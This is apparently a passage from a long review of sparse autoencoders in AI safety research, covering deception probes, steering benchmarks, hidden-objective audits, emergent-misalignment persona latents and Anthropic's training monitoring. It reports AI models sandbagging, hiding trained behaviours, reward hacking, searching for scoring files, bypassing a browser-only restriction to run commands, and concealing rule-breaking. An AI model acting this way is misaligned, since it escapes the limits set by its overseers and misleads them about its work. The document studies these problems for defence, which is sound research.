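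Marks considered one kind of detection experiment fair to interpretability, in which people use their understanding of latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) supports this idea without using an SAE. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 principal components of a model's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most. A language model described each direction from example texts and rated how well it should carry over to other kinds of deception. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports of insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Choosing directions by meaning can therefore help a detector generalise, even if the directions don't come from an SAE. Yoo and Skapars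 tested only one model and one set of training examples.

### When labels are missing or misleading

The case for SAEs is strongest when labelled examples can't separate the danger from something else. Marks gives the example of a model that tells people what it thinks they believe, instead of what it believes. If the two agree in every example that researchers can check, no probe can learn the difference from those labels, but someone might still recognise the right latent from its description. In their experiment on professors and nurses, Marks and his colleagues used human judgements about latents to remove gender from a classifier, without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the task less impressive than it had seemed. A reader asked whether labelled examples would often fall short like this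 in practice, since researchers could put the effort they spend on interpretability into making better examples.

SAEs may also have an advantage when some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that about a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset differed from the majority answer of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE latent for ungrammatical text did better than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall. The SAE had learned this latent without the labels, so it had not learned their mistakes. However, the researchers could also find many of the same errors by looking at the sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

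An SAE can also explain another detector's alarms. Rahman proposes using a linear probe to flag prompts and then showing a reviewer the latents that were most active on them. For 98 per cent of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active latents had a description related to safety. Showing that such explanations are specific to harmful prompts would also require the same figure for harmless ones.

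A shortage of labels is a weaker reason to use an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAE probes even with very few examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) points out that probes need new labels whenever a developer releases a model or wants to monitor a new kind of harm. But a new model also needs a new SAE, which takes far more compute to train than a probe.

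## Can their features be used to change a model's behaviour?

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that amplifying a single latent can make a model keep returning to one subject in its answers. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often this works with less carefully chosen latents, how much it degrades the model's text, and whether simpler methods work better.

### Adding, clamping and removing

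Adding a latent's direction changes every token by the same amount, while clamping sets the latent to the same strength on every token. If a latent has strength 3 on one token and 0 on the next, adding 5 raises the direction's contribution to 8 and 5, while clamping at 5 makes it 5 on both. Removing a latent means clamping it at zero, which subtracts 3 on the first token and does nothing on the second. An auditor who removes a latent from a whole conversation therefore leaves unchanged any token where the latent should have fired but didn't.

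Both edits can leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, but some researchers replace the model's activations with the decoder's output from the edited latents, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) do in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. This also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so some of the damage may come from the SAE rather than from the change to the latent.

A strong edit disturbs other concepts because feature directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 50 units of the first also adds 5 units along the second, which could be more than the second feature ever reaches in ordinary text. A weak edit may have no visible effect, and a very strong one can make the model repeat a single word.

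### AxBench

The best-known test of this trade-off is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It uses the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and sets of 500 concepts. Each method has to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

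$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1C+\dfrac1I+\dfrac1F}$$

An answer with a zero on any rating scores zero overall. Two answers in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which uses the same scoring, show the effect. With a latent for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a reminder to drink responsibly. That answer was rated 2, 2 and 1, and scored 1.5.

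The table shows AxBench's steering scores for the larger model, as Arad and colleagues reproduce them. Even the scores for prompting differ slightly between layers, because each layer had its own set of concepts.

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
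| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction per concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes the model with a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the matching latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |

AxBench also tested whether each method could recognise text containing a concept. Methods that read the activations directly, including the simple difference in means, did best, and SAEs were again uncompetitive. This agrees with most of the detection studies.

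Each concept came from the published description of a latent. This helped the SAEs, because the dictionary always had a latent described as representing the concept being tested. But a language model had written the descriptions, and when one was wrong, the latent scored worse for failing to produce something it had never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions could be poor.

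Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train models to follow instructions. Safety researchers have another reason to discount it, since a prompt depends on the model's cooperation, which they doubt when a model may be deceiving them. Steering with SAE features doesn't depend on cooperation, but neither do fine-tuning and the difference in means, and both scored higher than SAEs.

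### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. A description usually summarises the texts that activate a latent, which may reveal little about how the latent affects the model's output. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school" over and over, as if completing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 made words about hair more likely, and at the right strength it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

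To find latents of the second kind, the researchers identify the 20 tokens that a latent's direction favours most. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how far the highest-ranked of those tokens rises in the model's predictions. Calculating this output score takes only one pass through the model and no labelled examples. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third.

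Arad and colleagues got steering scores on AxBench of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 by keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. These are about three times the SAE scores in the AxBench paper, but filtering explains only part of the increase, and less than half of it at layer 31. Without any filter, they already got 0.293 and 0.387. They suggest that these unfiltered scores could be higher than AxBench's because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

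Filtering also removes concepts from the test. If the only latent for a concept has a low output score, the concept drops out of the SAE's average, while the scores for LoRA and the other methods still cover the full set. In the researchers' experiments on randomly chosen latents, even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60 per cent of them. Filtering is acceptable for someone who wants to find some latents that steer well, but not for someone who needs to control one particular behaviour.

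The output score also works better for concepts that have obvious words for a latent to promote, such as "hair". A model can deceive someone in ordinary words, so a latent that caused deception might have a low output score and fail the filter.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that many latents do not respond to steering even after selection. It kept latents that were more active on the task than on neutral text, then discarded those that barely changed the model's output. In Gemma 2 9B, 2.7 per cent of the remaining latents in layer 20 did not respond at any strength tested, compared with 46 per cent in layer 36, because later layers required stronger steering. Arad and colleagues found their best latents in later layers, so later latents may steer well when they work but be less likely to work.

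### What does supervision concede?

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They also chose a steering strength for each latent from 20 values.

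On Gemma 2 9B, the matches from several forums scored about as well at steering as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The researchers tuned the method on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on a second layer and four other forums, so the result isn't simply a product of that tuning. But they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

This result weakens AxBench's case against SAEs, but the method gives up much of what was supposed to make SAEs useful. An SAE can find concepts without labels, while this method needs labelled text to choose latents. Anyone with the same posts and tags could instead calculate a difference in means or fine-tune the model. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run either method on their tags, which may be easier than the AxBench concepts their LoRA score comes from. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than in AxBench,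 which they attribute to simpler labels, and LoRA might have improved too.

A safety team starts with a behaviour it wants to change and then needs a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead started with a large set of tags and kept the 50 best matches, so they tested only tags for which the dictionary happened to have a good latent.

However, the researchers used the labels only to choose among directions that the SAE had learned without them. Steering became only slightly worse when they left out the output score and matched latents to tags only by when the latents fired. The matched latents came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept. This is good evidence that a well-labelled latent often influences the concept it detects, and that poor labels caused part of AxBench's result. The remaining gap with prompting was mostly in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen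 and Hansen call steering "controlled" damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products. A model that has lost some fluency can still give researchers an informative answer, as when Anthropic steered Claude models to suppress their awareness of being tested.

The ratings can be too harsh. With a latent for cavalry turned up, the model replaced the chicken in "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Errors like this may lower the scores of latents whose labels are nearly right.

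### A simple vector on the same task

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compares SAE latents with mean activation differences. In one set of tests, Gemma 2 9B had to follow a formatting rule that its prompt didn't include. Xie calculated the mean difference by averaging the change in activations when the rule was added to other prompts. To choose SAE latents, Xie looked for ones that became prominent only when the rule was present.

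The simple vector made the model write valid JSON, a data format, 97.6 per cent of the time. Of three latents described as related to JSON, the best worked 43.9 per cent of the time, another 25.6 per cent, and the third never worked. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt worked 67.1 per cent of the time. The simple vector can include the whole change that the instruction makes to the activation, while a single latent covers only one part of it.

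The methods were much closer when the model had to write entirely in lower case. The simple vector succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time and the best latent 92.2 per cent. If the test used 90 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the difference is three answers. But neither of the two latents that worked had a description related to lower case, so an auditor who searched the dictionary by description would not have found them.

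Xie reports that SAEs did better than the simple vector on mathematical reasoning. A constant push made the model repeat words such as "Since", so Xie used a strong push on the first token and reduced it quickly:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k}$$

Here *t* counts the tokens written so far, and *ω* and *k* set how fast the push fades. The push had almost disappeared after eight or nine tokens, and by then the model had begun to solve the problem step by step. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt. A brief push like this can start a model on a useful routine, but it would not be enough to suppress a behaviour that might appear at any point in a long conversation.

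### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

It seems reasonable to expect that people can control a model better with a dictionary whose latents they understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They gave each SAE an automated interpretation score and an AxBench steering score, then compared every possible pair of SAEs.

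Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and how well they steered was 0.298, where 1 means the more interpretable SAE always steers better and −1 means it always steers worse. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear relationship among those with an L0 of 160 or more.

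The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the average steering score on every model. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when filtering by output score. The abstract reports an average improvement of 52.5 per cent over filtering by output score, but the average scores for the three models imply improvements of only 13 to 41 per cent. The new scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

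After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the most useful latents. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because each interpretability score is an average over a whole SAE, while the new steering scores cover only a few selected latents. Those few could be very clear even if many others in the SAE are obscure. The study therefore shows that average interpretability is a poor basis for choosing an SAE for steering, but it leaves open whether a clear latent steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE.

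### Suppressing a latent and suppressing a behaviour

AxBench measures whether a method can introduce a concept, but safety researchers more often want to stop a behaviour. This is harder, because one route is enough to produce a behaviour, while stopping it means blocking every route. Suppose a later layer produces flattery when the activation's dot product with some direction *w* exceeds 1. Leaving out the constant term, the SAE splits this dot product into contributions from the latents and the reconstruction error *e*:

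$$w\cdot x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot d_i)+w\cdot e$$

Suppose a model flatters when the contributions towards flattery total more than 1. The latent labelled "flattery" contributes 1.2, two narrower latents contribute 0.5 each, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error contributes 0.3, for a total of 2.5. Removing only the flattery latent leaves 1.3, so the model still flatters. Removing all three latents leaves 0.3 and stops the flattery, but if the narrower latents represent congratulations and favourable reviews, the model may also become worse at writing those. If the error alone contributed more than 1, removing all three latents would not stop the flattery.

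Feature splitting and absorption both create related latents of this kind. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives some evidence that they matter for steering. It found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results, and that latents with directions similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well. Someone who wants to introduce a concept can use these neighbours as alternatives, but if the goal is to suppress it, each neighbour may be another way for the model to produce the behaviour.

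An edit can also miss information that the model has already moved to another token. In the first-letter experiments, Gemma copied the letter to a later token partway through the network, so removing a latent from the original token after that point would be too late.

Suppression can still work when the concept is narrow or when someone identifies most of the relevant latents. Marks and colleagues used it to remove most of the influence of gender from their classifier of professions. Wu and colleagues cite another success, in which researchers used SAEs to stop a model from using regular expressions (a notation for matching text patterns) in its code. Both aims were easy to define and check. Flattery is harder to check, because a model that has stopped flattering people in the test prompts may still do so in a different kind of conversation.

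### Partial suppression and unlearning

Completely removing a latent also removes its legitimate uses. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared full removal with partial suppression on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. With partial suppression, SAE latents allowed more precise control than the models' own neurons.

Their own method decides how much to suppress a latent by comparing how often it reaches each strength on texts with and without the concept. The idea is that some strengths are much better evidence of the concept than others. Suppose a latent reaches strength 5 almost only in texts about the concept, but reaches strength 1 equally often in other texts. Reducing it sharply at 5 and only a little at 1 would preserve more of its other uses.

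The researchers report that their method was highly effective at removing concepts and raised perplexity less than the other interventions they tested. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a smaller rise means less damage to the model's predictions overall. This is encouraging evidence about side effects, but neurons are a weak comparison because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A small average rise in perplexity can also hide a large loss in one subject. If a model's loss rises by 1 on 1 per cent of tokens and stays the same on the rest, its perplexity rises by only about 1 per cent.

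Unlearning is more demanding because the model must lose specific knowledge, such as dangerous technical information, while keeping everything else. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as the negative side of steering and list several attempts to do it with SAEs. So far the results have not shown that SAEs can do this dependably, and the failures contributed to Google DeepMind's change of priorities.

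Suppressing latents to remove dangerous knowledge is likely to have side effects because that knowledge overlaps with ordinary knowledge. Latents for laboratory methods, for example, may contribute to answers about both a pathogen and a routine medical test. Suppressing these general latents harms both answers, while suppressing only a few very specific ones protects the answer about the test but leaves more of the answer about the pathogen intact.

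Researchers also have trouble measuring whether deleting latents removes one concept and spares others. The two tests of this in Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks were the only two that failed badly. A good score on either is therefore poor evidence that an SAE can make a model unlearn something safely.

Even a successful edit to activations leaves the model's weights unchanged. The knowledge is still stored there, so the edit works only while someone keeps applying it. A company can ensure this when it runs the model on its own servers, but not after it releases the weights. A wrong answer during the edit also doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely failed to retrieve it on that prompt. To find out, researchers need to ask varied questions and make serious attempts to recover the information. They also need to check that the model can still do harmless work that depends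 on related knowledge.

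## Do they find problems that nobody had specified in advance?

Training a detector or steering a model requires choosing a concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position* (published at ICML in 2026), argue that this explains SAEs' disappointing results on these tasks. In their view, SAEs are strong tools for discovering unknown concepts, though they may be weak tools for acting on known ones.

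### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

A task has a known concept when the researcher specifies the concept in advance, as in checking whether a text mentions dogs. In other tasks, the researcher has to find the concept, as in working out what makes people click on a headline. That concept need not be new to science, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

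An SAE helps with the second kind of question by providing a long list of candidates. In the headline example, researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. In a study led by Movva, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases. Peng and colleagues also cite a study that used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had begun the second line, so the model seemed to be planning its rhyme.

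The failures they discuss are in detection, steering and unlearning, where someone names the concept first, so the distinction fits the results they had in 2025. But researchers had compared SAEs with strong alternatives on hundreds of known concepts, while an example like the couplet shows only that the method found something, not that a simpler method would have missed it.

### Checking a lead without the autoencoder

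Peng and colleagues argue more convincingly that a researcher can check a discovery without the SAE. Once a latent has led someone to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can test the idea by labeling the headlines for surprise directly, without using the activations. If the latent fires on only half the surprising headlines, the new labels will cover the other half, whereas a detector that relied on the latent would miss them.

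An incomplete SAE dictionary can still be useful. Suppose a model has 20 problems and an SAE search returns 50 leads, eight of which turn out to be real problems. If each lead takes two hours to check, the auditor spends 100 hours, or 12.5 hours per real problem. The auditor misses 12 problems, but the evidence for the other eight is as good as it would be with a perfect dictionary.

The check has to use new data, because a search through thousands of latents will turn up coincidences. Suppose an auditor compares two collections of text that don't differ, using 65,536 latents and a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate. About 655 latents will seem to differ, but only six or seven of them will seem to differ again when the auditor repeats the test on new text.

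### The hidden-objective audit

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had fine-tuned a model to pursue. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that some teams used SAEs to identify the objective and trace it to the training data.

This is good evidence that an SAE can contribute to a search for an unknown problem, but weaker evidence that the teams needed one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes two techniques from the same audit that don't require access to activations. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other gives it plain text to continue outside the chat format. Both can bring out information that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Anyone able to trace the problem to the training data could also have searched that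 data directly. If prompting can recover the secret, a successful audit doesn't show that the interpretability tools were necessary, a problem that *Pando* (2026) calls the elicitation confounder.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools for finding hidden behaviours, including SAEs. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the version, and in 58.0 per cent when a second model also wrote varied passages for the version to continue. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

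The agent could make ten guesses in each run. One correct guess counted as success, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses.

The test may have been somewhat unfair to SAEs. The agent saw the 50 strongest latents at each token, but only on 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that depends on context. Some labels may also have been missing. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) used Goodfire's SAE for the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B and found descriptions for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. They suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which an auditor would most want to see. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use a tool or to recognise good evidence, so a skilled person might have done better with the same latents.

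### Personas in a fine-tuned model

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers used an SAE to investigate why the narrow training had such broad effects.

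Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token, and read the middle layer of GPT-4o. They had trained it on the base model, before any chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment and calculated how much each latent's average strength had risen:

$$\Delta_i=\bar f_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models, ranked the latents by it and kept the top 1,000.

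A latent can become more active without causing the misbehaviour, so the researchers tested the candidates by steering. They added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of those, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that could make the original model misaligned. Subtracting the same directions from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

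The most effective latent was tenth in the ranking. In ordinary text it fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fired on jailbreaks that tell the model to play such a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others represented kinds of sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it.

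A further experiment supports this explanation. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model made it better at predicting the text in every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting the text in almost all the correct-advice ones. Training on bad advice therefore tends to strengthen this direction, even if nothing else in the model changes.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly normal rates. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private model or SAE.

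### Would a simpler method have found the personas?

Wang and colleagues describe a study by Soligo and others that used a simpler method to find a direction that controls the misalignment. The study calculated the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding persona directions before anyone had made the model misaligned. It compares their effects with those of random directions, which helps rule out that any large edit would have done the same.

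The SAE did make it easier to say what the directions represented and to separate their effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did increase factual errors. Reading the models' written reasoning also provided a clue, because reasoning models that OpenAI had trained to give bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" there. Wang and colleagues say from experience that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did, but they didn't measure this.

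The false leads are hard to count because some of the 990 candidates that the researchers discarded, out of 1,000, may have had real but weaker effects. The automated search tested about 1,600 combinations of latent and strength, and left ten latents for people to interpret closely. That is a manageable amount of human work if an automatic test can reject the rest.

The researchers could run such a test because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. The SAE helped them find its cause. To get closer to discovering the problem itself, they ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read the first hundred descriptions would have seen all four along with 96 others, but would have had no misalignment prompts to test them with.

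The persona latent might also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. At 5 per cent, an auditor would have had a lead, but the usual test wouldn't have confirmed it. Stronger evidence comes from a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its persona latent was more active, and other tests then found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

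### Searching large collections of text

An auditor can also use an SAE to search the text a model has produced or learned from. Jiang and colleagues pass each document through a "reader" model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and record each latent's maximum activation. The documents can come from any model, including one whose activations are private, because the SAE only needs the reader's activations.

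To compare two models, the researchers look for latents that fire on a larger share of one model's answers than of the other's. They found that Grok 4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models did. The SAE method found larger differences than the two language-model baselines, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. It costs less partly because it reads each answer once and reuses the latents for every comparison.

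They also searched for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly. If *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>* are the shares of documents on which two latents fire, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the share on which both do, the score is

$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}\right)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

The co-occurrence score is zero for independent latents and one for latents that only ever fire together. Suppose a latent for Croatian fires on 10 of 1,000 documents, and a latent for emojis fires on those 10 and two others. Their score is 0.96, even though the pattern appears in only 1 per cent of the collection. Jiang and colleagues planted patterns like this in ten documents among 990 others. The SAE method recovered them, while a language model given the whole collection found them inconsistently, depending on the order of the documents.

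The same formula can produce false leads. If two latents each fire only once and happen to fire on the same document, they get a perfect score, and a dictionary of 65,536 latents contains more than two billion pairs. To check the pairs, the researchers had a language model relabel the documents for each concept, then recalculated the scores. The SAE's pairs generally held up better in this check than those from a language model or a topic model, but people still had to look through many of them to find the interesting ones.

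Their best example came from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt were correlated with latents for hope in the response, because a set of mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase for problems that had several parts and a named character, including some coding problems. This confirmation didn't depend on the SAE. Their language-model baseline had missed the correlation, but counting repeated phrases in the responses would probably have revealed the phrase, though not necessarily what triggered it.

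### A stronger baseline

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison between models, using an improved baseline. In this baseline, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, the researchers grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. Neel Nanda co-wrote both this study and Jiang and colleagues' study.

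Kempf and colleagues also objected to the earlier measure of success, the difference in how often two models show a behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a share *F* of answer pairs and points to the right model with accuracy *A*, that difference is *F*(2*A* − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as one that appears in every pair but is right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They measured frequency and accuracy separately, on 500 prompts that neither method had used to generate its hypotheses.

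The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. Both found that a version of Qwen 2.5 fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful answers. The language-model method described the advice as unethical or dangerous, while the SAE method described it as simplified or overconfident. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A judge also usually confirmed a larger share of its hypotheses on the data that produced them, so the SAE method tended to generate more false leads. Kempf and colleagues didn't score cost, so the SAE method may still be cheaper for repeated comparisons.

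Neither method found that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was female. The assumption rarely appeared in the model's answers to the prompts used. A reader model can't find a difference that isn't in the text, however good its dictionary is, but an SAE applied to Gemma's own activations might have detected it.

### Where the distinction breaks down

Later results don't divide as neatly into known and unknown concepts as those that Peng and colleagues considered. Rakuten's monitor for personal data succeeded with a known concept, while the AuditBench results were disappointing with unknown ones. Peng and colleagues allow for exceptions like Rakuten's, since they don't claim that SAEs will always fail on known concepts. The AuditBench results are more damaging, because finding unknown problems is supposed to be the method's strength.

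CHIVE, the system presented in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), is another difficult case because it discovered thousands of unexpected behaviours without using an SAE. It collected 30 answers to each prompt, had a language model look for something odd, and then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE changed the parameter names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

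Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether SAEs helped another agent predict which edits would change a behaviour. The agent could make five requests, each showing the 15 most active latents, with descriptions, at up to 32 tokens. It did no better than an agent that saw only the conversation. The latents sometimes revealed a useful association, but at other times they were misleading or missed the relevant information. The researchers contrast this result with earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped.

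In each question, the agent judged a possible cause it had been given, so the test doesn't show that SAEs are bad at suggesting causes. But CHIVE shows that an auditor can find many problems nobody had specified by reading answers and changing prompts. SAEs are more likely to find something this approach misses when a pattern is spread over too many documents for a language model to notice reliably, or when training has changed a model's activations in ways that don't yet show in its answers.

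## How have developers used them on frontier models?

A developer can examine a new model's activations throughout training, before outsiders have access. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, covering what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes in detail how the company used an SAE on this frontier model. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, for defending software, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Early versions sometimes broke rules to finish a task, and in a few cases they hid what they had done.

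### One tool among several

Anthropic trained the SAE on activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The activations came from a snapshot of the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The card doesn't give the number of latents, L0 or explained variance, so readers can't compare this SAE with the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet. In some cases the researchers identified important latents by calculating how sensitive the model's output was to each latent's strength.

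They used several other tools alongside the SAE, and it is easy to credit the SAE with results that came from the others.

| Tool | Main uses on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| SAE latents | Flagging training transcripts, describing single episodes, some steering |
| Activation verbaliser | Describing the same episodes, measuring unspoken awareness of being tested |
| Contrastive vectors | Suppressing awareness of being tested, and a second, noisier measure of it |
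| Emotion and persona vectors | Testing what makes destructive actions more or less likely |

An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. It can invent details, so Anthropic gives weight to a concept only when it appears consistently in the verbaliser's descriptions, especially across several tokens. A contrastive vector is the difference in mean activations between matched prompts with and without a concept. The emotion and persona vectors come from similar comparisons, and none of these vectors needs an SAE.

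### Monitoring during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. This can teach it reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic used SAE latents to look for reward hacking and other problems in training transcripts.

The researchers began with a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. To find latents matching each concept, they used an automated pipeline to produce pairs of texts with and without it. They added other latents they had noticed while investigating particular transcripts. At intervals during post-training, they sampled new transcripts and recorded each latent's peak activation in each one. They flagged a transcript when a peak was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. A pipeline based on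 Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters where a latent had activated for an innocuous reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

If the calibration set is typical, each latent flags about 1 per cent of transcripts even when nothing is wrong. Together, 100 such latents firing independently would flag about 63 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). When real problems are rare, most of these flags are false, so much depends on how the flagged transcripts are sorted. Anthropic doesn't report how many latents it monitored, how many transcripts they flagged or how many of those contained real problems.

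It describes three flagged episodes. In one, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for, and eventually found, files about how its task would be scored. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser, but it decided it couldn't finish the task with the tools it had and found another way to run commands on the computer. Latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as it did so.

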